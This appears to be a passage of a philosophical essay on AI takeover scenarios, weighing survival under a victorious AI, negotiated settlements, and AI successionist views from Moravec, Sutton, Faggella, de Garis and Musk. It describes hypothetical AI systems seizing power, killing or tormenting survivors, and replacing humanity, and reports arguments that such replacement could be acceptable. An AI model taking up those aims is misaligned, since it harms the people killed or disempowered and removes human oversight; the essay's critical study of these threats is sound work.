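This seems perverse to anyone who thinks first of the dead, but neither man is claiming that the nuclear war would be the smaller tragedy for the people in it. The definitions pick out disasters that nobody can repair. They also leave room for argument about what "potential" includes. A person who thinks that humanity could achieve nearly everything worthwhile on one planet might not count a self-governing remnant with secure possession of Earth as an existential catastrophe at all. (Bostrom's wording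 raises the further possibility that the victors, who also began on Earth, could fulfil some of the potential themselves.)

*Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partly misaligned AI systems, shows that an outcome can be both a catastrophe and worth accepting. In its example, an AI system that could almost certainly defeat humanity offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe in return for the rest. Taking the deal is vastly better than fighting and probably losing, but people who receive such an offer have already failed catastrophically at making AI share their goals. People could therefore be right to accept such a peace at the end of a war even if it was wrong to risk the war to get it.

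### Freedom and unfinished projects

Many people want to run their own lives even when someone else would do it better, so they could object to living under a victor whatever the number of future lives. An adult whose parents still chose her job and husband would have a complaint even if they chose well. If self-government has value apart from its results, people ruled by a victor would lose something even if it treated them well.

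How people lose power may matter too. Matthew Barnett considers a violent AI takeover morally bad, but he thinks a transfer of power that people agree to, through law and trade, would probably be good or at least neutral. The survivors of a war would not have freely consented, because they would have accepted the terms to avoid being killed. Their children would not have agreed at all, which is also an objection to a peaceful transfer that later generations cannot reverse.

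The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason to care about the long future. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living out their full lives but knowing that an asteroid will destroy Earth thirty days after they die. He expects many people would lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer researchers would have little reason to go on, since any cure would come too late, and even music and scholarship might seem less worthwhile. He concludes that much of what people value depends, more than they usually realise, on others living after them.

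Samuel Scheffler argues that many activities would matter less to people who knew that humanity would die out soon after them. Survivors with children and grandchildren would avoid this loss, because they could teach their language, religion or recipes to people who would go on using them. If the winning AI forbade children, Scheffler's argument would apply in full, because the last generation would know that it was the last. Even if the AI let those people live out their natural lives, it would take away some of what made their lives worthwhile.

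Other projects would lose their point even if the surviving population never died out. Nobody needs to look for a cure that the victor already has. But this would also be true under a friendly superintelligence, so the research isn't pointless because people lack power. Power matters more for projects such as political reform, where people want to decide something themselves. Members of a town council that a machine could quickly overrule might still enjoy their debates but find it hard to take them seriously.

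One could instead ignore all these projects and ask only how well the survivors live on average. Parfit has a strong objection to this. He imagines a disease that makes nearly everyone sterile, while French scientists make just enough antidote for France. Without the disease, the French would be slightly better off than with it, and billions of other people would also have good lives, though not quite as good as those of the French. Yet the average is higher if only the French survive, because the less fortunate people are never born. Parfit calls it absurd to conclude that this smaller population would be the better outcome. For the same reason, the fact that a few survivors lived comfortably could not show that little had been lost.

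### What a billionth of the galaxies is worth

Ord estimates that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the total, which implies that about 15 billion galaxies are within reach. A billionth of that is 15 galaxies, or 1.5 trillion stars if each galaxy has 100 billion.

Suppose people could have filled 15 billion galaxies with good lives but kept only 15. A utilitarian who thinks that value grows in proportion to resources would call this nearly total defeat, because 99.9999999% of the possible value would be gone. Someone who mainly wants the people now alive to have long and happy lives would call it plenty, because an equal split among eight billion people would give each person about 190 stars.

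In between are views on which extra resources matter less and less. Suppose that every tenfold increase is worth the same amount, starting from the sunlight that falls on Earth. Going from there to 1.5 trillion stars takes about 21.5 tenfold increases, and going to all the reachable stars takes about 30.5. The billionth would then be worth

21.5 / 30.5 ≈ 70%

of the whole. So the same 15 galaxies are worth a billionth of everything on one scale and most of it on another, although both scales agree that more is better.

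The number of reachable galaxies makes little difference to this disagreement. Ord's count assumes travel at almost the speed of light. A ship at constant speed covers a distance proportional to that speed, so the volume within reach is proportional to the speed cubed. At a tenth of the speed of light, people could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, and a billionth share of those would contain 1.5 billion stars. Most people would still consider that more than enough, though a utilitarian would still think almost everything had been lost.

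But people might not receive the billionth that a victor gave up. When Greenblatt and Christiano estimate what the victor would give up to spare people, they mostly count what it would lose by waiting. By Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars. People might get only Earth in return, which has a value of zero on the scale of tenfold increases because the scale starts at Earth. Earth would still be enough for a family that wants to live safely in its own town.

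The idea that extra resources eventually stop mattering also has a weakness. Parfit says most people believe that the number of good lives has value, but only up to a limit in any period. They rarely believe that the badness of suffering has a similar limit. In a large enough population, the good would then stop growing while the bad kept adding up. Even if ten billion people had good lives for every one who suffered terribly, the total could be worse than no future people at all. Parfit rejects that result. Anyone who argues that 15 galaxies are plenty because good lives have limited value would need a way to avoid it.

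Soares and Shulman disagreed about these priorities in 2023. Soares had written that an AI system indifferent to people would kill them, but he did not claim to be sure they would get nothing. They might get an asteroid turned into a computer, a place in an alien zoo, or perhaps even a star. He had given this little thought because it "doesn't much matter" compared with the future of the rest of the universe.

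Shulman replied that most people care much more about whether they, their families and their society will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If false, the claim that AI would almost certainly kill everyone could frighten people who would be less worried about losing the galaxies. He thought this would be deceptive, just as it would be for climate activists to say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone.

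Soares denied misleading anyone. He said that nearly all the futures he could foresee for people involved something he would plainly call death. He also guessed that people who claim to care mainly about themselves and their loved ones would change their minds if they thought about it more.

The study by Schubert and colleagues gives Soares some support, since people moved towards Parfit's view when the researchers drew their attention to the long term. But participants were judging how bad various disasters would be, and people can agree that a lost future is terrible and still put their children first. Shulman's point about honesty doesn't depend on who is right about values, because anyone deciding how much risk to accept needs to know whether they are likely to die.

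### When survival would be worse than death

Some survivors might wish that the war had killed them. Parfit imagines a world in which tyrants make nearly everyone else suffer so much that their lives are "much worse than nothing". The victims would kill themselves if they could, but the tyrants have made this impossible. A victorious AI with advanced medicine could likewise make survivors suffer and prevent them from killing themselves.

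In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts a drastic change to a person without her consent as a death. But survivors could suffer without being changed in this way, and his estimates of deaths do not include that suffering.

A victor could be cruel to survivors even if cruelty were only a minor goal. One of Christiano's readers asked why an AI system that devoted a trillionth of its resources to kindness should not devote another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering, or to exercising arbitrary power. The reader thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer the AI to kill everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for people that they would hate. But he thought spite was much less likely in machines than in humans, because an AI system would gain nothing from it during training.

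That answer is less reassuring if developers train AI systems to beat each other, since Clifton expects such competition to produce something like spite. Even without spite, a warring system could hurt people to extract concessions from a rival that cares about them.

Suppose that a surviving person has a chance h of a terrible life and otherwise has a good one. If the terrible life is k times as bad as the good one is good, she should prefer survival to death only when

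h < 1 / (1 + k)

If a terrible life would be as bad as a good life would be good, survival is a better gamble than extinction as long as the chance of a terrible life is below half. If the terrible life would be a hundred times as bad, because it lasts much longer or hurts much more, the chance has to be below about 1%. Nobody knows what the chance is, so a person who worries mostly about extreme suffering could reasonably regard uncertain survival as worse than extinction, while someone else could reasonably hope to live.

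### Barnett's case for a negotiated outcome

People might take more risks with AI now if they think they could survive an AI takeover. Barnett, the best-known defender of the view that conflict with AI systems would probably end in a bargain, also wants AI development to go faster.

Barnett starts from Fearon's result that both sides usually do better by agreeing than by fighting. He points out that economic models of war already treat strangers, companies and countries as having entirely different goals, yet do not predict constant war. So he thinks it is a mistake to expect war just because an AI system's goals differ from people's. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* says that taking power from humanity would help with many different goals, so AI systems with such goals will try to do it. Barnett answers that a takeover attempt could fail or be discovered beforehand,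 while a system that got rich lawfully could get much of what it wanted without that risk.

Barnett also asks people to imagine genetically engineered humans who become far cleverer than everyone else. Most expect these humans to trade and compromise with the rest, and usually say this is because the new humans would share our values. He replies that the models depend on what each side would lose in a war and do not require shared values.

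One critic accepts that negotiation is likely but thinks people would do badly from it, because they could demand no more than the AI system would lose by exterminating them. Barnett has suggested that people might live well with a very small share of resources, such as 0.01%, but the critic objects that they would need much more at first, when Earth's resources are nearly all there is. If everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, eight billion people would occupy about 4% of Earth's land, or 400 times Barnett's figure. For the AI to gain from conceding this much, people would have to be able to destroy at least as much of what it wanted. The critic doubts that they could do so even with every nuclear weapon in the world.

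People and machines might also badly misjudge their chances of winning, which is one of the causes of war Fearon identifies. Barnett replies that people already deal with each other irrationally, yet most of them live in peace at any given time. This is a fair reply about misjudgement, but it does not answer the objection that an agreement may not last, because the AI system loses less by breaking its word as it grows stronger. Another of Barnett's critics compares people in that position to landlords after a communist takeover, who consumed a great deal, produced little and had nobody with a strong reason to protect them.

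*AGI & War* makes a related objection to the economist Garett Jones, who argued that powerful people today seldom find it worthwhile to destroy the powerless. According to the essay, this is because people now produce most of what is valuable, so killing them destroys much of what an attacker might want. An AI system that could produce those things itself would lose far less by killing people.

Barnett's models also assume that people are one of the two sides. His argument gives some reason to expect peace between two AI systems, but much less reason to expect that people would have a good place in it.

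### Whether the hope of survival justifies more risk

Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if AI transforms the economy this century. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in seven years. He accepts this risk partly because he expects AI to produce medical breakthroughs that save billions of lives, and partly because he doubts that a pause would reduce the risk much.

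A simple calculation shows how much the hope of survival could matter to this choice. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI would have saved all of them, which is very generous to the case for haste. A year's delay then loses 0.75% of present lives. It is still worthwhile for someone who cares only about those lives if it lowers the risk of an AI takeover by enough. If half of humanity survives a takeover, and a survivor's life is worth v compared with 1 for a good life and 0 for death, the necessary fall in risk is

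0.75 / (1 − 0.5v) percentage points

| What the person cares about | What a takeover would do | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Kill everyone | 0.75 points |
| People now alive | Kill half and leave the rest with good lives | 1.5 points |
| People now alive | Kill half and leave the rest with lives half as good | 1 point |
| People now alive | Kill half and leave the rest with lives as bad as a good life is good | 0.5 points |
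| Total future value | Take nearly all of it, whoever survives | 0.00000002 points |

The last row uses Ord's estimate of the loss from a year's delay. For someone who cares about total future value, a remnant's survival makes almost no difference, because a takeover loses nearly all of that value either way. For someone who cares only about people now alive, comfortable survival at most doubles the reduction in risk needed to justify waiting. If delay would not lower the risk, as Barnett comes close to saying, waiting is pointless in every row. The practical dispute is therefore mostly about whether delay would make AI safer.

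Greenblatt draws a similar conclusion in his notes for Redwood Research. He thinks people should probably act much the same whether a takeover kills 25% of people on average or 90%, and whether it has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. People would lose power in any of these cases, and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano likewise says that the chance of billions of deaths is unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

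The reader who asked Christiano about cruelty thought this understated the difference. The reader argued that a selfish person who hears that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone may assume the other 50% is a small utopia, and prefer that gamble to a long pause in which she is likely to die of old age. Christiano answered that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of death. He thought differences of that size mattered less in practice than whether people believed a takeover could happen at all.

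Greenblatt's advice seems roughly right for people who would face the same risks as everyone else. The danger is greater if the people making the decisions expect to be among the survivors. An AI company head who has a bunker, or a government that expects its own AI system to protect its leaders, might accept a war that kills 99% of everyone else. The hope that some people would survive would then make those who could start such a war more willing to do so, and the people most likely to die would have had no say.

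## Whether replacement by the victors would be acceptable

If the victors of an AI war killed everyone, or if people died out over the following centuries, AI systems would replace humanity. A few writers think this could be good, and journalists have begun to call them AI successionists. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand the world over to it even if humanity went extinct.

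### Machines as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early case for accepting replacement by machines in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would learn from human culture, carry on its work and outlive people as children outlive their parents. Few people consider it a tragedy that their grandchildren will run the world after them. Moravec did not want the machines to kill anyone. He expected people to enjoy a long retirement, paid for by taxes on automated companies, and to bow out once they had nothing left to contribute.

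Comparing the machines to descendants is somewhat persuasive because humanity will change anyway. Over a million years, evolution or genetic engineering could make our biological descendants as different from us as we are from *Homo erectus*. Someone who would be glad for those descendants to flourish needs a reason to feel differently about machines that think, feel and remember where they came from.

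Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and again in a 2025 interview that succession to AI is inevitable. He reasons that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole or can decide how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

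Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, that does not make it good; murder is wrong even though everyone eventually dies. He also says that people can choose to see the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear. He has said he would prefer the change to be voluntary, but a war would impose it on people.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the research firm Emerj, has done most to specify which machines would deserve to take over. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor be conscious, preferably with a richer range of experience than people have, and that it keep developing new abilities and new forms of value, a process he calls autopoiesis. An unconscious system that only filled the galaxies with paper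 clips would meet neither criterion.

Faggella compares life to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He wants the flame to survive, whatever carries it next. But he also wants governments to coordinate on AI, because he expects an arms race to produce an unworthy successor. A person can therefore accept his argument and still be horrified by the winner of an AI war.

### De Garis's war over building them

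The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expects people to go to war over this question before the machines can fight anyone. One side would want to build superintelligent machines, and the other would want to stop them. He rejected the film scenario of humans against machines in an interview with Vice, because he thought people would become alarmed before the machines were very clever.

In *The Artilect War*, de Garis calls the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He calculates that a human brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second, and that a handheld device storing one bit on each atom could process 10⁴⁰, making it 10²⁴ times as fast. He accepts that speed alone would not make the device intelligent. He predicts that humanity will divide into three camps over whether to build such machines.

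The Cosmists want to build godlike beings. They think human concerns are tiny in a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and the project gives them something like a religion. They also think nobody can stop the work, because the industry will be the largest in the world and neither the American nor the Chinese military can risk falling behind.

The Terrans fear that artilects would come to see people as pests. Engineers would probably produce the machines by a kind of artificial evolution, so nobody could predict their behavior. The Terrans also consider the Cosmists selfish for risking the lives of people who want no part in the project, and would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives.

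The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Some of them hope this will end the quarrel, since everyone could do the same. De Garis expects it to bring the war closer, because Terrans would see more advanced Cyborgs in daily life and consider them hardly different from artilects.

In his scenario, household robots get cleverer every year and political parties form around the three positions. Extremists assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans know they will lose any war that starts after the artilects exist, so they seize the world government and begin a purge. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments and have weapons ready. The Terrans face the same commitment problem that makes Fearon's declining states attack, because the Cosmists cannot credibly promise that the machines will be harmless later.

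De Garis expects billions of deaths, a figure he gets by extending a line through the death tolls of the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are a poor basis for a trend, and no war since 1945 has continued it. The simulations of nuclear famine support his figure better than his graph does, since a war between the United States and Russia could starve billions whatever its cause.

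Hugo de Garis describes himself as "highly ambivalent" and fears that the war will kill his grandchildren. But at the time he was directing a project in China to build an artificial brain, and he told Vice that it would be "tragic" for humanity to freeze its development at the present level. He also admitted there that artilects might wipe people out without noticing, just as he kills bacteria when he walks across a carpet. His work and hopes put him closer to the Cosmists, though he doesn't call himself one in either source.

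### Musk's post and Torres's reply

On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has nothing more to do. Musk had used the image as a worry in August 2014, when he hoped that people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he still voices concern about AI safety.

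Many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus and Dean Ball of OpenAI, took the post to mean that machines should replace people. The post does not say this, and a civilisation could send superintelligence to the stars while its founders stayed comfortably at home. Musk's other remarks help explain that reading. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*, he told The Economist in 2026 that people will not be in charge of much cleverer machines, just as chimpanzees are not in charge of people. He put the chance that AI contributes to human extinction at 10 to 20%, and concluded that it is better to keep building because nobody can realistically stop the technology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, thinks Musk has decided he will be content as long as the AI systems are conscious and intelligent,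 though Musk did not say this himself.

The philosopher Émile Torres replied to Musk on 14 October. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) treats Musk's post as one version of a wider ideal in which machines or digital posthumans inherit the future. Another version comes from AI 2040, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, in which people willingly give all power to "virtuous" superintelligences and then live in a utopia run by them. Torres objects that people's only job would be to build the machines and hand over control.

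Torres also complains that supporters of such plans have not thought hard about how the world would move from human rule to AI rule. Torres writes that nearly all of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive do not want a superintelligence to take over. Torres finds it highly doubtful that they will change their minds once they understand what is on offer, as supporters may hope, because most people do not want to live as software or colonise galaxies. Torres offers a hypothesis about what might happen and recommends only debate and persuasion.

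The figure of 8.3 billion is rhetorical, since it counts everyone alive, including Musk and Faggella. De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and they usually split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40. But people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not typical, and a vote to build the machines is not consent to be replaced by them. Torres is probably right that very few people would choose replacement.

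It is less clear that disempowerment and replacement are the same. In another post, *AI Almost Started World War III with China*, Torres (2026) argues that even a "safe" superintelligence would most likely lead to the disempowerment and eventual extinction of the biological species. Torres counts a future in which people upload their minds as extinction, whereas people who want to upload expect to survive it. That part of the dispute depends on whether a copy of a person's mind is that person. But people who upload voluntarily would at least have chosen to do so, unlike those killed in an AI war.

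### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

The successionist argument depends on the machines being conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be them. Moravec's grandchildren are a comfort because they will have lives of their own. If the victors felt nothing, they could explore every galaxy without anyone benefiting, and replacement would amount to extinction even if the machines kept running.

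Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about what consciousness requires. Functionalists think that a machine that processes information in the right way would be conscious, whatever it is made of. Under the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none even if it perfectly simulated a brain. Susan Schneider suggests that a superintelligence might not need consciousness, because it might be an expert at everything and expertise reduces the need for conscious attention. People concentrate hard when they learn to drive, for example, but later do it almost without noticing.

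Asking the victors would not settle the matter, because a system trained on human writing could describe feelings convincingly without having any.

A successionist might reply that a small chance of consciousness is enough. Suppose a civilisation of conscious machines would be worth a thousand times as much as the whole human future, and a civilisation of unconscious ones would be worth nothing. Someone who multiplies value by probability should then prefer replacement whenever the chance of consciousness is above 0.1%. But the same calculation gives a strong reason to find out first whether the machines would be conscious. Ord estimates that a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies, so ten years of research would lose two parts in a billion. The research would be worth doing if it raised the chance of conscious successors by more than that. A lost war would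 remove this option, because people could no longer make anyone wait.

### Whether greater ability brings higher status

Suppose the victors are conscious and have far richer minds than ours. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral status comes in degrees and depends on mental capacities such as planning, self-awareness and complex preferences, which is why he thinks a person counts for more than a mouse. One way to express the idea is to multiply each being's welfare by its status. If a person has a status of 1 and an AI system has a status of 10, an hour of the same pain is ten times as bad when the AI system suffers it.

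Kagan thinks status also affects rights. Most people who believe in a right not to be killed think a large enough emergency could override it, and Kagan suggests that a smaller emergency is enough to override an animal's right. If so, a being far above people might be entitled to kill them for reasons that would not justify one person killing another. Kagan accepts that some beings could have a higher status than ours, but he suggests that in practice the hierarchy should have only a few broad levels, so that a genius does not outrank other people. This would not help people much if a superintelligence belonged on a level of its own.

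Peter Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, so the same pain is equally bad in a mouse, a person or a machine. This removes Kagan's multiplier for status, but a machine's interests could still outweigh a person's if it felt more or lived much longer. Allen Buchanan argues that status has a threshold, and that any being able to give reasons and respond to them has the full status of a person. Extra intelligence adds nothing to that status, just as a professor has no stronger right to life than a cleaner. A defender of Kagan can answer that it is suspiciously convenient for the scale to stop at the highest point people have reached.

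The threshold view still seems the better account of what people owe each other, because societies that ranked people by ability have treated those at the bottom very badly. It is less certain to hold for minds unlike any that have existed. But even if Kagan is right, the hierarchy would not justify replacement by most victors. Winning a war takes strategy and industry, neither of which guarantees a rich inner life. Higher status would also not excuse killing people for no good reason, just as someone who thinks that people outrank dogs can still object to killing every dog on Earth to make a factory slightly larger.

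### Siding with one's own kind

Bernard Williams rejects the idea that people should wait for a verdict on their worth. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, he imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who know much more than we do and conclude that the universe would be better without us. A person who agreed with their reasoning might feel obliged to help them. Williams thinks the right question to ask such a person is which side they are on.

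He does not claim that humans are the most important creatures in the universe. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything is important, and that people can only judge what matters from within human life. From there, someone's being human is already a reason to help her, regardless of her intelligence.

The obvious objection is that this preference for humans resembles racism. A white supremacist also prefers his own kind and may see no need for a further reason. Williams answers that racists have seldom relied on race alone. They usually say that the people they oppress are stupid, lazy or dangerous, and these claims are false. By contrast, "She's a human being" works as a reason without any false claim behind it. He also points out that racists excluded their victims from an argument those victims could have joined. Animals cannot join it, so the only question in their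 case is how people should treat them.

Singer objected that people have often asked "whose side are you on?" during wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone who thought their own side was in the wrong. This serious objection applies especially to machines. A superintelligence could argue its own case better than any human, so Williams's point about animals would not cover it. If two AI systems were conscious and one had done nothing to harm people, destroying it because it was not human would look a lot like the prejudices Williams wanted to distinguish from favoring humans.

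His argument works better as a defence of refusing to step aside. A woman who fights to save her children does not have to prove they are worth more than the strangers who want their house. People could likewise admit the victors were wonderful beings and still refuse to die for them. This would give people a right to go on living, but not to torture or enslave machines.

### Consent, and a way for both to live

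The newcomers' worth also does not settle whether they may take what belongs to others. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for her organs, even to save five people who would make better use of life. Existing people have not agreed to be replaced, and a war would give them no chance to refuse. Even some people building these systems oppose handing over power voluntarily. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

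Consent could make a slow disappearance much less objectionable. If each generation freely chose to have fewer children or to upload their minds, humanity might end after several centuries without anyone being wronged. Torres's 2023 book *Human Extinction* distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct. Someone may see nothing terrible in a universe without people and still find the way they disappeared monstrous. After a war, the objection to how people disappeared would apply in full, however good the victors' civilisation became.

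Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom question whether anyone has to choose between people and machines. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), they describe "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that could get far more wellbeing out of the same resources than a person can. Such minds might run thousands of times faster than a brain, need very little energy, or feel pleasures more intense than any human has felt. A utilitarian would seem to have to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world:

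| Who gets the resources | Value to a utilitarian, compared with the best option | Value from an ordinary human point of view, compared with the best option |
|---|---|---|
| People get everything | Very low | 100% |
| Digital minds get everything | 100% | Very low |
| Digital minds get 99.99%, people get 0.01% | About 99.99% | More than 90% |

The last figure is a guess based on how rich digital minds could make the world, but it does not have to be accurate. If the two sides fought over the first two options with equal chances of winning, each could expect only about half of what it wanted, even before counting the damage. The shared option gives both sides nearly everything they wanted.

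This is perhaps the strongest objection to complete replacement, because it holds even if the successors are as valuable as Moravec and Faggella hope. Killing everyone instead of sharing would gain the successors only a ten-thousandth of the resources. A successionist would have to say that this gain is worth eight billion lives. On a strict total view it might be, since a ten-thousandth of the reachable galaxies could support a great many happy machines, but few people hold a view that strict once they see what it requires.

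Shulman and Bostrom think that sharing with digital minds would require society to regulate how they reproduce. If a million digital minds doubled in number every day, they would outnumber humanity after fourteen days, and a law that gave every individual an equal share or an equal vote would soon leave people with almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom describe what a decent victor would do, but a victor could ignore their proposal.

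### What a war selects for

Unlike parents, who can influence what their children are like, people would have little influence over which AI system won a war. The war would select for the ability to win, and a system can have that ability without being conscious, kind or interested in anything worthwhile.

Bostrom described the general danger in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). In one scenario, uploaded minds compete for work and hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better. Eventually the programs do everything, and nobody conscious is left. In another, the minds are still conscious but have given up humour, art, play and friendship, because those who spend time on them fall behind. Bostrom thinks that only a singleton could reliably stop this, by taxing or restricting the joyless competitors. Rivalry between AI systems might protect people in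 the short run, but it could therefore make the successors less worthy.

Dan Hendrycks argues in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023) that evolution can occur outside biology, wherever individuals differ, features pass from one generation to the next, and some features spread more than others. AI systems already meet these conditions, because companies copy and modify the models that do well. Hendrycks worries mainly about how the resulting systems would treat people, but the same process could remove consciousness if it were a handicap.

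A single war may select only weakly against consciousness, just as it would select only weakly against concern for people. Suppose half of a large population of AI systems is conscious, and conscious systems survive each round of fighting r times as often as the others. Each round then multiplies the odds that a survivor is conscious by r.

| Relative survival of conscious systems (r) | Share conscious after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds |
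|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 37% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 62% | 87% |

If consciousness makes no difference to fighting, the winner is as likely to be conscious as any other contestant. Nobody knows whether consciousness makes a system more or less likely to win. Some animals became conscious over hundreds of millions of years of fighting and competing, so consciousness presumably helped them or came with something that did. Machines may have other ways to get the same benefit.

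Kindness is not obviously a handicap either, because armies and alliances depend on cooperation. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won more than three quarters of their wars since 1815. Alexander Downes later disputed how they counted draws and countries that joined wars late. If societies that treat their members well also fight well, war could favour some of the qualities people would want in a successor.

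But the kindness that helps a group win wars may not extend to outsiders. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated early human groups and found that altruism towards one's own group and hostility to outsiders could evolve together, although neither would have spread alone. AI victors of this type might have friendships and a rich common life, and be worthy successors by Faggella's standards, even though they had killed everyone else. Victors might also cooperate without friendship, since a million copies of one system, all with the same goal, could work together as smoothly as the cells of a body and with no more affection.

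The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has looked for a reason to think that more of what people value would survive if several powers shared the victory, but has not found a strong one. The worry is that two sets of values that differ only slightly may lead to very different worlds when a powerful system pursues them to the extreme. If one victor would fill the universe with paper clips, twenty victors might fill it with paper clips, staples and drawing pins, and people would value that outcome no more than the first.

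Carlsmith considers a few possible answers. One of the twenty might share your values, but an exact match is unlikely. The rivals might also keep each other from pursuing anything to the extreme, or their constant contact might produce a healthier world than any of them would have designed. He thinks the last idea deserves more work, but he doesn't see how it would make the result better by the standards of someone whose values none of the rivals shared. He adds that paper clips may be a misleading example. A system with slightly wrong ideas about honesty and helpfulness might act much like a good one, unless it took those ideas very far.

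Suppose again that each system independently has a 10% chance of valuing the right things. If one system wins, there is a 10% chance that it uses the whole universe well. If twenty systems divide the universe equally, on average two of them will use their shares well, which is also a tenth of the total. A utilitarian who counts every galaxy equally should therefore be indifferent between the two outcomes. But with twenty systems, as with Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, the chance that at least one has good values is 88%. Someone who thinks that using the first twentieth of the universe well would provide half of everything worth having should value the divided universe at 44% of the maximum or more, compared with 10% for a single winner.

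A settlement between many systems could preserve that advantage, which would be lost if one system won a war outright. Carlsmith points out that fear of slightly different values can make systems fight, because each may regard a future under its rival as nearly worthless. He suggests that credible promises to share power would make such conflicts less likely. They would also give more than one kind of mind a share in the future, possibly including human minds.
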